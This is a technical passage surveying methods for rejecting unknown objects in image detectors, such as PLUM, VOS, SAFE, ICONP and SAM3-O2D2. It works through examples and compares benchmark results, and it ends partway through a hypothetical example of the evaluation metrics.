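Deep deterministic uncertainty tries to prevent collapse during training. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, train a classifier whose features f(x) should satisfy, for any two inputs,

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

The lower bound stops different inputs from collapsing onto one point, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

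Spectral normalisation and residual connections in the network encourage this. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines spectral normalisation as dividing a layer's weights by their largest singular value, which is the most that the layer can stretch any vector. Residual connections add a block's input to its output. If the block stretches differences by at most a factor of 0.9 before the addition, two inputs one unit apart end up between 0.1 and 1.9 units apart after it, so they can't coincide.

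After training, the method fits one Gaussian per class to the output of the last convolutional layer, with a separate covariance for each class. It uses the density of the whole mixture as its score. Montoya and colleagues compute a similar mixture density on the features of detected objects.

With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the density had an AUROC of 0.979 on house numbers, compared with 0.944 for softmax entropy. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like CIFAR-10's, where the AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.913. On a difficult set of images from outside ImageNet's classes, a network with both safeguards reached 0.594, compared with 0.517 for one with neither.

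The smaller gain on similar images is unsurprising, because the constraint preserves distances between inputs, and the distance between two photographs is a poor guide to what they show. Photographs of two horses in different light can differ more in their pixels than photographs of a horse and a zebra in the same field. The constraint can keep the network from discarding the zebra's stripes without making them prominent. The constraint also requires retraining the network.

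### PLUM: an earlier layer and a fairer comparison

PLUM, from *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026), leaves the detector unchanged and uses an earlier layer. Lee, Park and Kang look for the deepest layer that does not exist solely to detect the known classes. Their Faster R-CNN has a four-stage backbone (res2 to res5), followed by a feature pyramid, two fully connected layers (fc1 and fc2) and the logits. The pyramid combines the backbone stages into maps at several resolutions for objects of different sizes. They put the "task boundary" between res5 and the pyramid, so PLUM uses res5.

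For each detection, it performs five steps:

1. Divide the part of the res5 output inside the proposal box into 7 by 7 cells and average them into one vector of 2,048 numbers.
2. Scale the vector to length 1.
3. Compute the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which is the raw score.
4. Subtract the raw score that a fitted line predicts for a known box of this area.
5. Rank the result among known boxes of similar size and with the same border contact.

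PLUM computes the class means and the shared covariance from the detector's own detections on half of the training images. It uses another quarter of the images for the lines in step 4 and the last quarter for the reference boxes in step 5. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably, so PLUM mixes the measured matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix. This keeps directions with almost no measured spread from dominating the distance.

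Step 5 deals with a problem specific to detectors. The distance of a known object from its class mean changes with the size of its box and with whether the image border cuts off the object. Lee, Park and Kang give an artificial example with equal numbers of small and large boxes. Known objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Unknown objects lie 2 units farther out in both sizes.

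When a known and an unknown object are the same size, the known one has the smaller distance in 92% of pairs. In half of all pairs, the sizes differ, and the smaller object nearly always has the larger distance. These pairs are therefore nearly always ranked incorrectly when the known object is the small one and correctly when it is the large one. Ranking all boxes together gives an AUROC of about 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.71. Comparing each box only with others of its size brings the AUROC back to 0.92.

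PLUM sorts boxes into eight groups. It uses the square root of a box's area to assign it to one of four size classes, divided at 112, 224 and 448 pixels, then splits each class by whether the box touches the border.

### One rank by hand

The rank of a box with score S, among n reference boxes from its group, is

u = (1 + number of reference scores ≤ S) / (n + 1)

Suppose a group has 19 reference boxes, and their lowest scores after step 4 are −3.4, −2.6 and −2.2. A zebra labelled "horse" has a raw score of −43.6, and the line predicts −40 for a known box of that area, so S is −3.6. No reference score is that low, so u = 1/20 = 0.05. A real horse with S = −2.4 has two reference scores below it, so u = 3/20 = 0.15. A test at the 5% level rejects the zebra and keeps the horse. In a real example from the paper, the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with 0.96 confidence, and PLUM gave it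 a rank of 0.002.

The rank controls false alarms through an argument called conformal prediction. Suppose the new box contains a known object and its score is exchangeable with the 19 reference scores, meaning that all orderings of the 20 scores are equally likely. Then the new score has a 1/20 chance of being the lowest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The argument does not require a Gaussian and works for any score, even a bad one, but it does not guarantee how many unknown objects the test catches.

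The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over possible sets of reference boxes. A particular set of 19 has about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of giving a false alarm rate above 10%. With 2,000 reference boxes, the rate would almost always lie between 4% and 6%. Small groups also limit how strict the threshold can be, because the lowest possible rank with n reference boxes is 1/(n + 1). Two groups of large boxes on BDD100K have 68 and 97 reference boxes, so they can never produce a rejection at the 1% level.

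Exchangeability is doubtful here because the reference boxes, like GMM-Det's mixtures, come from training images and so may not be typical of known objects in new images. Boxes from the same image also resemble each other. If the reference images show only clear roads, snow would break the assumption, and the false alarm rate for snow-covered cars could rise far above 5%.

Lee, Park and Kang therefore prove a second bound that does not require exchangeability. Under this bound, the false alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus δ, which measures how far the scores of new known boxes have shifted downwards from the reference scores. On validation images, δ was at most 5.2 percentage points in any group. When all boxes shared one ranking, δ reached 21 to 49 points, depending on the detector and dataset.

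PLUM also made false alarm rates more even across groups. On VOC, with a single threshold set to reject 5% of all known boxes, the share rejected ranged from 0.05% in one group to 20.1% in another. With PLUM, it ranged from 0.8% to 7.5%. On BDD100K, PLUM narrowed the range from 0–36.6% to 2.6–5.8%. Grouping by border as well as size mattered there, because grouping by size alone still left one group at 36.2%.

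### The layers compared

To compare layers, Lee, Park and Kang applied the same distance to each stage of a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC. The first two AUROC columns show averages over unknown objects from COCO and OpenImages, and the last two show the results for each dataset separately.

| Layer | One threshold for all boxes | Ranked within groups | Ranked, COCO | Ranked, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
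| res2 | 0.725 | 0.868 | 0.804 | 0.933 |
| res3 | 0.669 | 0.884 | 0.828 | 0.940 |
| res4 | 0.635 | 0.897 | 0.861 | 0.934 |
| res5 | 0.742 | 0.930 | 0.915 | 0.945 |
| feature pyramid | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.821 |
| fc1 | 0.547 | 0.602 | 0.607 | 0.597 |
| fc2 | 0.585 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.653 |
| logits | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 0.768 |

With one threshold, the logits look like the best layer, at 0.780 against 0.742 for res5. Ranking boxes within groups puts res5 ahead, at 0.930 against 0.769 for the logits. Ranking preserves the order of boxes inside each group, so res5 improves only because boxes from different groups are no longer compared. Such comparisons make up about 83% of all pairs. The res5 distance evidently depends heavily on box size and border contact, while the logit distance hardly does.

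Feature collapse explains only part of this table. Each logit is a weighted sum of the fc2 features, so the logits can't contain information that fc2 lacks, yet the logits score 0.769 and fc2 scores 0.650. The fc2 features must therefore contain evidence that the distance misses. Lee, Park and Kang acknowledge that a classifier trained on a late layer can still find such evidence, whereas a distance dilutes it when it lies in only a few directions.

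The largest drop also comes after the task boundary, between the pyramid and fc1. Fully connected layers respond to the object's position inside the box, which adds variation unrelated to its class. When Lee, Park and Kang shifted the boxes at random, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis score on fc2 fell by 8 to 16 points, while PLUM's fell by at most 0.6.

The backbone may also benefit from pretraining, since developers usually start it from weights trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include the zebra. A res5 layer that separates zebras from horses may do so because this earlier training included labelled zebras, and the experiments do not rule this out.

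The same pattern appeared in Deformable DETR, a faster-training variant of DETR. On VOC, ranked distances gave an AUROC of 0.929 in the backbone and 0.488 in the decoder, the part that produces the final boxes. On BDD100K, however, ranking reduced the backbone's AUROC from 0.958 to 0.944. Only 2.7% of the known detections there touched the image border, compared with about a third of the unknown ones, so border contact alone was evidence that an object was unknown. Ranking within groups removes that evidence, which is an improvement if the difference is an accident of the datasets but a loss if unknown objects do enter a camera's view from the side more often.

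### PLUM's benchmark results and its warning

The next table gives AUROC and FPR95 for Faster R-CNN on four pairings of known and unknown data. VOS and SIREN retrain the detector, while SAFE trains a small extra network.

| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.832 / 72.0% | 0.814 / 74.6% | 0.759 / 80.8% | 0.771 / 79.0% |
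| Energy | 0.836 / 57.4% | 0.826 / 59.7% | 0.775 / 60.0% | 0.792 / 56.0% |
| Mahalanobis on fc2 | 0.580 / 96.9% | 0.554 / 97.6% | 0.881 / 57.0% | 0.871 / 59.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.847 / 60.3% | 0.820 / 60.8% | 0.901 / 42.5% | 0.908 / 39.4% |
| VOS | 0.896 / 46.4% | 0.857 / 54.4% | 0.865 / 45.9% | 0.887 / 37.0% |
| SIREN | 0.884 / 51.7% | 0.872 / 53.1% | not reported | not reported |
| SAFE | 0.786 / 51.1% | 0.907 / 24.0% | 0.920 / 23.9% | 0.953 / 14.0% |
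| PLUM | 0.915 / 44.2% | 0.945 / 29.3% | 0.951 / 24.4% | 0.975 / 13.9% |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in every column. It needs no retraining, and it uses a distance that does badly on VOC when taken from fc2. But it is far from solving the problem. On VOC with COCO, a threshold that keeps 95% of the known detections also keeps 44% of the unknown ones. In one case, a zebra that closely resembled a horse was accepted as a known object.

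In this benchmark, the known and unknown objects come from different datasets, so a score can separate them using differences between the datasets rather than the objects. To check for this, Lee, Park and Kang placed boxes at random on parts of each image where the detector had found nothing. A score that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of 0.5 on these background boxes. With VOC as the known data and OpenImages as the unknown, PLUM's AUROC was 0.735, so it could partly separate the two datasets without any detected object in the box. On the other three pairings, its AUROC was within 0.06 of 0.5.

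The style or processing of the photographs probably accounts for part of the OpenImages result. Some background boxes may have covered unknown objects that the detector ignored, but that would apply to COCO images too, where the effect was small. Early layers such as res2 respond to local patterns rather than whole objects, yet in the layer table res2 reaches 0.933 on OpenImages and only 0.804 on COCO.

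When Lee, Park and Kang took the known objects from COCO images as well, PLUM's AUROC changed by only 0.6 points, while SAFE's fell by 28.4. The COCO column therefore looks like the better guide to the layers, and it still clearly favours res5.

### Why GMM-Det could succeed with logits

GMM-Det reached an AUROC of 0.931 using the logits of a Faster R-CNN on VOC, while PLUM's distance on logits reached 0.769. PLUM's comparison table does not include GMM-Det, so the two figures come from different experiments.

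The detectors differed in that PLUM's had no anchor loss to gather the logits around fixed centres. This difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since Miller and colleagues found that larger mixtures could work about as well without the anchor loss.

The scores differed more. PLUM's version uses one mean per class and first scales the logits to length 1. This makes the logits (5, −5) and (1, −1) identical, although GMM-Det would accept the first as a cow and reject the second. The logit row in the layer table therefore shows how well PLUM's distance works on logits, and another score might do better.

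The test data differed too. Miller and colleagues took known and unknown objects from the same dataset and matched detections to labelled objects. PLUM's results come from the benchmark that Montoya and colleagues criticise, which sorts detections only by which dataset the image came from.

A fair test would train Faster R-CNN on Miller and colleagues' 15 known classes, with and without the anchor loss, and apply both scores to the same detections, matched to the labelled objects of the five held-out classes. It would run GMM-Det's mixtures on the logits with and without ranking within groups, since the ranking works with any score. It would run PLUM's distance on both res5 and the logits. If the mixtures on ranked logits matched PLUM on res5, the low results in the logit row would be due to the distance rather than the layer. If res5 did better under both kinds of training, the case for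 using the backbone would be much stronger.

Such a test should also repeat the comparison with a backbone that has never been trained on labelled sheep, trains or sofas. If the advantage of res5 then disappeared, it would have come from earlier training on the supposedly unknown classes. The test would need several training runs and several choices of held-out classes, and it should give more weight to the true positive rate at an open-set error rate of 5% than to AUROC.

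## Training on outliers and consulting pretrained models

GMM-Det and PLUM use only known objects, so neither estimates the density q of unknown ones. A classifier trained to separate known objects from examples of unknown ones would learn the ratio of the two densities directly, but no developer has examples of every object a detector may encounter. Some methods therefore train on artificial outliers or on the real unknown objects that are available. Others use a large pretrained model that recognises many objects outside the detector's classes.

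### VOS: outliers from the edge of each class

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, make their outliers as feature vectors, which is easier than generating convincing images. VOS stands for "virtual outlier synthesis". It changes the training of Faster R-CNN as follows:

1. Train the detector normally for two-thirds of its schedule, which on VOC means 12,000 of 18,000 iterations. Before that point, the features of different classes are not distinct enough for Gaussians to describe them well.
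2. Keep a queue of recent feature vectors for each class, taken from the layer just before the logits. From the queues, estimate one mean per class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, as in the Mahalanobis score.
3. Draw 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian and keep the one with the lowest density as an outlier.
4. Pass the outliers through the last layer to obtain their logits, and compute an energy for each outlier and each real object.
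5. Add a loss that pushes the two groups of energies apart.

The energy is a weighted version of the one introduced earlier:

E = −log Σ_k w_k exp(l_k)

The detector learns the weights w_k, which compensate for classes with very different numbers of training objects. A small network φ turns the energy into another number, and a sigmoid turns that into a probability that the object is known:

p_known = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E)))

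The extra loss is −log p_known for a real object and −log(1 − p_known) for an outlier. Du and colleagues add it to the usual classification and box losses with a weight of 0.1.

Suppose for simplicity that φ leaves the energy unchanged. A cow with an energy of −5 has a p_known of 0.993 and almost no loss. An outlier with an energy of −2 has a p_known of 0.88 and a loss of 2.13, so training raises its energy. At an energy of 3, its p_known and loss would both be about 0.05.

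After training, VOS no longer needs the Gaussians and uses p_known as the rejection score. GMM-Det instead fits its mixtures after training and uses their density as the score. If a zebra and a horse have the same logits, both methods give them the same score. Training on outliers may make the last layer give some weight to stripes, but the outliers enter the network at that layer, so they can't restore a difference that earlier layers have discarded.

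The two scores also produce different boundaries. A Gaussian density falls in every direction from its centre, so a single threshold can enclose a class. Each logit, however, is a weighted sum of the features, so if a step away from the cow centre lowers it, an equal step in the opposite direction raises it. With positive weights w_k, no single threshold on the energy can therefore enclose a class on all sides. The network φ can partly compensate by also giving a low score to objects with unusually low energy.

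VOS's outliers, each the least likely of 10,000 samples from a Gaussian, are only about 10% farther from the centre than typical samples. This is because the features have 1,024 dimensions, where a typical sample is about 32 standard deviations from the centre and the least likely of 10,000 is at about 35. In two dimensions, half of all samples lie within 1.2 standard deviations of the centre, while the least likely of 10,000 is typically at about 4.3. VOS's outliers therefore surround each class closely, as Du and colleagues intended. But their directions are random, and a sheep may differ from cows in a direction that the samples rarely cover.

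### What the outliers add

With VOC as the known data and COCO as the unknown, VOS lowered FPR95 from 56.9% with the ordinary energy score to 47.5%. Accuracy on known classes did not fall (48.9 mAP, compared with 48.7).

Du and colleagues repeated the training on the same pairing with other kinds of outliers. AUROC was 0.837 with images from a generative network and 0.860 with random Gaussian noise in place of features, compared with 0.887 for VOS. Fitting Gaussians to the classes thus raised AUROC by 0.027 over plain noise, about twice the standard deviation between VOS's training runs. Background boxes gave only 0.635 to 0.773. Real objects from OpenImages gave 0.902, only slightly better than VOS's artificial outliers.

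The loss also mattered. When Du and colleagues used the same outliers to train an additional "unknown" class, FPR95 rose from 47.5% to 65.3%.

With BDD100K as the known data, VOS returned 25% more boxes on unknown objects than ordinary Faster R-CNN and rejected 63% more. Whether it accepts fewer of these boxes overall depends on the share that the ordinary detector rejected. If the ordinary detector rejected 60 of 100 boxes, VOS would return 125 and reject 98, so the number accepted would fall from 40 to 27. If it rejected only 30, the number accepted would rise from 70 to 76.

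SIREN, a 2022 method that is also a chapter of *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025), retrains the detector without outliers. A small network projects each object's features onto a sphere, and training gathers each class around a centre μ. SIREN describes each class with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. Its log-density at a point z is κ μᵀz plus a constant, so a larger κ means a tighter class. The rejection score is either the highest class density or the distance to a nearby training vector. Retraining with SIREN was not reliably better or worse than retraining with VOS in the Deformable DETR results that *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) takes from earlier work. SIREN had a lower AUROC on VOC with COCO (0.787 against 0.888) and a higher one on BDD100K with COCO (0.894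 against 0.783).

### SAFE: a small network on a frozen detector

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) leaves the detector unchanged and trains a separate network on activations from its backbone. These come from layers that combine a residual connection with batch normalisation, of which the common ResNet-50 backbone has four. Residual connections help to preserve differences between inputs, as in deep deterministic uncertainty. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each activation and divides by a standard deviation, both estimated on the training data. When an object doesn't fit those statistics, the normalised activations can be abnormally large.

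The small network needs examples of abnormal activations, so Wilson and colleagues make a perturbed copy of each training image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the detector's loss, and the formula shifts every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases that loss. SAFE then takes features from the four layers, inside the same boxes in the original and perturbed images, and trains the small network to tell clean features from perturbed ones. In use, the network scores each detection from the features of the unmodified image.

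A cow is still a cow after perturbation, so the method relies on unknown objects affecting the four layers in a similar way to the perturbation. The table gives the published AUROC and FPR95 for VOS and SAFE with two backbones. The known data comes first in each column heading.

| Method and backbone | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS, ResNet-50 | 0.887 / 47.5% | 0.852 / 51.3% | 0.869 / 44.3% | 0.885 / 35.5% |
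| VOS, RegNetX | 0.890 / 47.8% | 0.876 / 48.3% | 0.891 / 36.6% | 0.921 / 27.2% |
| SAFE, ResNet-50 | 0.803 / 47.4% | 0.923 / 20.1% | 0.890 / 32.6% | 0.946 / 16.0% |
| SAFE, RegNetX | 0.870 / 36.3% | 0.944 / 17.7% | 0.939 / 21.7% | 0.960 / 14.0% |

SAFE did much better than VOS on OpenImages. On VOC with COCO, the ResNet-50 versions of the two had almost the same FPR95, but SAFE's AUROC was lower. Since SAFE learns to recognise small changes in pixel values, it may partly respond to differences in how the two datasets' photographs were taken or processed. SAFE's AUROC fell sharply in the PLUM experiments once the known objects also came from COCO, which supports this explanation.

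Wilson and colleagues tested whether the choice of layers matters. Sixteen other layers, chosen at random, gave an AUROC of 0.730 on OpenImages, compared with 0.923 for the four selected layers. But the 12 remaining residual layers reached 0.913, and on COCO they scored slightly higher than the selected four (0.819 against 0.803). Residual connections therefore seem to matter more than the exact choice of layers.

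The size of the perturbation is harder to choose in advance. Wilson and colleagues used an ε of 8 for ResNet-50 and 1 for RegNetX. On ResNet-50, values between 4 and 8 worked well with both training sets, but that result comes from tests on the benchmark's unknown objects, which a developer would not have.

### Known and unknown objects from the same dataset

Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, argue that a method can succeed on the usual benchmark by telling datasets apart. They still used a detector trained on VOC, but took both the known and the unknown test objects from COCO. The table compares AUROC and FPR95 in the usual setting and theirs. The unknown objects come from COCO in both.

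| Method | Known objects from VOC | Known objects from COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.785 / 74.3% | 0.741 / 81.6% |
| Energy | 0.776 / 64.3% | 0.760 / 70.1% |
| Largest logit | 0.777 / 63.9% | 0.760 / 69.6% |
| VOS | 0.875 / 49.1% | 0.744 / 81.7% |

VOS no longer led, performing no better than plain softmax confidence. Its FPR95 was higher than that of the energy score or the largest logit, neither of which requires retraining.

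There are two possible reasons for the fall. In the usual test, VOS may have gained from differences between VOC and COCO photographs that are unrelated to the objects. In the new test, the known objects also come from photographs unlike the training data, so VOS may be rejecting COCO cows because they don't look like VOC cows. Caldarella and colleagues consider the new test closer to real use, since a deployed detector rarely sees images from its training dataset.

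Testing on Miller and colleagues' VOC and COCO splits could separate the two reasons, because the known and unknown objects in these splits come from the same dataset as the training images. If VOS still outperformed energy on them, its main problem would be sensitivity to new surroundings. GMM-Det's results come from these splits, so a difference between datasets can't explain them, but the results don't show how well GMM-Det would perform on known objects from a new dataset.

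### Learning from corrections after deployment

Caldarella and colleagues propose collecting real unknown objects while the detector is in use. Their method, ICONP, adds a small network to a frozen detector and classifies each detection as known or unknown. People then confirm or reject these classifications, without drawing boxes or naming classes, and the network trains on their answers.

Its main loss is contrastive, which means that it compares pairs of objects. For an object i with representation z_i, it is

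L_i = −(1/|P_i|) Σ_{p in P_i} log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_p)/τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) ]

P_i contains the other objects with the same answer, known or unknown. The similarity sim is the cosine of the angle between two representations, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose a cow is compared with one other known object and one sheep, with τ = 0.1. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.5, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. If both are 0.5, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training therefore moves known objects closer to each other and unknown ones away from them. A final layer then learns to turn each representation into a score.

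To test whether corrections help with new classes, Caldarella and colleagues divided the COCO test data into six groups with different unknown classes. They trained on five groups in turn and tested on the sixth. ICONP's FPR95 fell from 40.4% after the first session to 25.0% after the fifth. An ordinary binary classifier trained on the same answers improved by only 2.5 percentage points.

In a larger test with 60 known classes from COCO and 96 unknown ones from OpenImages, ICONP's FPR95 fell from 65.6% to 41.5%, while the ordinary classifier's fell from 64.9% to 50.2%. To keep what they had learned, the networks trained on new features along with stored features from earlier sessions, which took up about 4 kilobytes per object.

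These results show the value of real unknown objects, but comparing them with VOS would be unfair because VOS uses none. Before any feedback, ICONP also had no clear advantage over the ordinary classifier. When all test objects came from COCO, its FPR95 was 45.4%, compared with 44.8% for the classifier. ICONP needs an initial labelled set from the place where the detector will work, and people can correct only the detections they are shown, which exclude any objects the detector ignored.

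In work for the 2025 robotics conference IROS, He and colleagues fine-tuned YOLO detectors on unknown objects that resemble known ones. Similar objects are a sensible choice because a detector trained to recognize horses has more to learn from zebras than from wrenches. Unlike ICONP, fine-tuning changes the detector itself. The detector may stop returning a box for the zebra, which removes the open-set error but leaves the zebra undetected. Fine-tuning may also lower the detector's confidence scores for real horses, so a developer would have to recheck accuracy on known classes.

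### Negative-Aware Norm: a signal for objects of any class

*Beyond Known Objects* uses a few labelled unknown objects for a different purpose, which is to learn its objectness score. The detector, NAN-SPOT, builds on Deformable DETR, and the score depends partly on the Negative-Aware Norm of the last hidden layer:

NAN(z) = (Σ_i |z_i|) / (number of positive z_i)

The feature vectors (4, 0, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 2, 1) both sum to 6. The first has two positive values and a norm of 3, while the second has four positive values and a norm of 1.5. The norm is therefore high when a few features respond strongly.

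In image classification, researchers had used this norm to separate known from unknown images. In a detector, it was more useful for separating objects of any class from background. The study measured the distance between the score distributions of different groups, where 0 means that two distributions coincide. The distance between unknown objects and background was 0.126 for confidence and 0.195 for the norm. The distance between unknown and known objects was 0.405 for confidence and only 0.172 for the norm.

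The norm also responds to small fragments and image edges, so NAN-SPOT combines it with the class confidence, the box's size and its distance from the image border. A random forest or a small neural network learns the combination from about 400 images with labelled known and unknown objects. Training takes one to two minutes on a single graphics card. The four detectors in the comparison took between 140 and 476 hours to train, though on different hardware.

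NAN-SPOT's test set, COCO-Open, has 890 images with 1,853 labelled unknown objects. The random-forest version found 39.2% of them, slightly more than the 37.6% found by PROB, the best of the earlier detectors on this measure. The figure fell to 37.4% without the norm and to 34.7% without class confidence.

Open-set errors fell more, from 881 with the best earlier detector to 308 with NAN-SPOT. But NAN-SPOT made the same number with both ways of learning the combination, which suggests that its confidence threshold of 0.25 largely determined the number, much as the higher threshold did in Han and colleagues' experiment. On LVIS, a dataset with many more classes, NAN-SPOT made the fewest errors but had a higher wilderness impact than three of the four earlier detectors.

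### Comparing a detection with a pretrained model

Models trained on huge collections of images and text can supply knowledge that the detector lacks. CLIP, for example, turns images and phrases into vectors so that a picture of a cow lies near the words "a cow". If the image inside a box has low similarity to the label the detector predicted, the detection may be an open-set error.

UNI-OOD, which Li, Motamedi and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, builds on CLIP. According to Görnhardt and colleagues, it processes the object and its background separately, using two copies of CLIP's image and text encoders, and computes a rejection score from both. It needs a few labelled examples of the known classes to fine-tune additional modules, and a developer has to repeat the fine-tuning for a new set of classes.

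RONIN, from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (2026), needs no fine-tuning. It erases the object in a box and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace it with a new object of the predicted class. If the detector has labelled an elephant as a cow, the new picture shows a cow and looks unlike the original. RONIN uses CLIP to compare the two pictures with each other and each picture with the label, then combines the three similarities.

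Görnhardt and colleagues replace this comparison with a second detection. SAM3 is a pretrained model that finds all objects in an image matching a short text prompt. Their method, SAM3-O2D2, works in four steps:

1. Run the ordinary detector and list the classes it predicts.
2. Prompt SAM3 with the name of each predicted class.
3. For each of the detector's boxes, look for SAM3 boxes of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.2.
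4. Use the highest SAM3 confidence among them as the rejection score. If there is no matching box, reject the detection.

For the elephant labelled "cow", SAM3 searches for cows and ideally detects none where the elephant is. The next table compares the two methods on Deformable DETR, again with AUROC and FPR95.

| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
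| RONIN | 0.923 / 25.4% | 0.931 / 18.9% | 0.929 / 26.0% | 0.919 / 23.3% |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 0.975 / 6.6% | 0.946 / 16.5% | 0.985 / 4.6% | 0.984 / 5.0% |

These figures come from the first 200 or 400 images of each dataset, so they are less precise than results on the full sets. Even so, an FPR95 of 6.6% on VOC with COCO is far below the 44.2% that Lee and colleagues report for PLUM on Faster R-CNN. SAM3 has an advantage over PLUM because it already recognizes elephants and zebras, which are unknown to the detector. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about performance on objects that are new to both models.

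SAM3-O2D2 also tolerated inaccurate boxes. When Görnhardt and colleagues randomly moved the box edges, its AUROC stayed at 0.975, while RONIN's fell from 0.907 to 0.884 at the strongest setting. Both methods did worse on small objects, where FPR95 rose to 21.7% for SAM3-O2D2 and 87.0% for RONIN, whose AUROC was no better than chance.

The low minimum IoU poses a risk that the benchmark does not test, because its images never contain known and unknown objects together. In a field with a cow beside a sheep, the detector may label the sheep as a cow, and SAM3 may find the real cow next to it. Two boxes of equal size, side by side, reach an IoU of 0.2 when they overlap by a third of their width, and SAM3-O2D2 would then accept the sheep as a cow. A higher minimum would reduce this risk. Raising it to 0.3 increased FPR95 on VOC with COCO from 6.6% to only 7.5%.

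### What each method needs

The methods differ in when they require extra work. Times per image exclude the detector itself and come from an NVIDIA A100 graphics card.

| Method | Before deployment | Added work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | retrain the detector with artificial outliers | energy and a small network |
| SIREN | retrain the detector with a projection network | class densities or a nearest-neighbour search |
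| SAFE | train a small network on clean and perturbed images | features from four layers and the small network |
| ICONP | train a small network on real unknown objects, then update it | the small network, plus human answers for later updates |
| NAN-SPOT | label about 400 images and train for one to two minutes | the norm and a small classifier |
| UNI-OOD | fine-tune additional modules on a few examples | two pairs of CLIP encoders and the modules |
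| RONIN | none | a diffusion model and CLIP, at least 0.48 seconds |
| SAM3-O2D2 | none | SAM3, about 0.1 seconds |

RONIN takes 0.48 seconds with five diffusion steps, but its results in the earlier table used 20 steps. SAM3-O2D2 takes 63 milliseconds to encode the image, plus 36 milliseconds to search for one class or 53 to search for three. GMM-Det added only 3.3 milliseconds to Faster R-CNN on an older graphics card. SAM3-O2D2 may therefore be better suited to a robot that can stop and check than to a car that must process many frames per second.

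Görnhardt and colleagues suggest searching for at most three classes per frame to limit the time. If the detector predicts more, SAM3 checks the three with the lowest average confidence and the system accepts all other detections as known. This rule leaves out the confident errors that a rejection score is most needed to catch. For example, the system could accept a sheep labelled "cow" with 98% confidence without checking it.

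### Open-vocabulary detectors and their prompts

If a model such as SAM3 can find almost anything that has a name, a developer might use it instead of a detector with fixed classes. Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World compare each box with a list of text prompts, so a developer can add a class by typing its name, without collecting images or retraining. Some people conclude that unknown objects no longer exist for these detectors.

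Dimity Miller, who led the work on GMM-Det, and her colleagues reject this conclusion in a study of vision-language models, because the list of prompts is still finite. The prompts, rather than the training labels, now determine which objects are known. Suppose the list contains only "cow" and "horse", and the detector accepts any box whose similarity to a prompt is above 0.25. If a zebra has a similarity of 0.20 to "cow" and 0.27 to "horse", the detector labels it a horse, even if the training data included thousands of zebras labelled "zebra".

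Adding "zebra" to the list would solve this case, since the zebra would probably match that prompt best, but the developer has to anticipate zebras. A much longer list would cover more objects but also create more ways to mislabel known ones. A horse might match "pony" or "mule" slightly better than "horse", and a system that acts only on horses would then discard a correct detection. A general prompt such as "animal" would fit horses and zebras equally well, so it could not separate them.

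The SAM3-O2D2 results are direct evidence that promptable models make open-set errors. On VOC with OpenImages, a threshold that kept 95% of the known detections also kept 16.5% of the unknown ones. In those cases, SAM3 had found an object of the prompted class where the benchmark counted an unknown object. The 16.5% is not SAM3's error rate as a standalone detector, because another detector had already chosen the boxes and made the same mistake. Images that mislead one model may be more likely to mislead another.

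SAM3-O2D2 avoids part of the problem by using SAM3 to check an existing label. It doesn't have to list every possible unknown object, because an elephant labelled "cow" fails the check for "cow" whether or not "elephant" is a prompt. An open-vocabulary detector working alone has no second prediction to compare with its own and still needs a rejection score, which the density and distance methods could in principle compute from its features.

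## What benchmarks of unknown-object rejection measure

Most of the AUROC and FPR95 figures for VOS, SAFE, PLUM and SAM3-O2D2 come from a benchmark that Du and colleagues released with VOS in 2022. Detectors are trained on either the 20 classes of VOC or the 10 of BDD100K, which include pedestrian, car and traffic sign. The unknown objects come from selected COCO and OpenImages pictures, which Du and colleagues checked by hand to confirm that they contained no known class.

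If that check succeeded, every detection in the selected pictures is wrong, so evaluators count them all as errors to reject. They count all detections on the VOC or BDD100K test images as correct. They don't compare boxes with annotations in either set, which saves work and lets them include errors on objects that nobody annotated.

A box on a bare wall counts as an error to reject if the picture is from COCO, but as a correct detection to keep if the picture is from VOC. Unknown objects that the detector returns no box for don't affect the result.

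### The metrics on one small image set

In a hypothetical example, a detector trained on VOC returns 20 boxes on known-class test images, and 16 are correct. A second group of images contains 20 annotated unknown objects (camels, giraffes and elephants). The detector returns only five boxes on these images. Four each cover a different unknown object and one covers empty background, so the detector misses the other 16 unknown objects.

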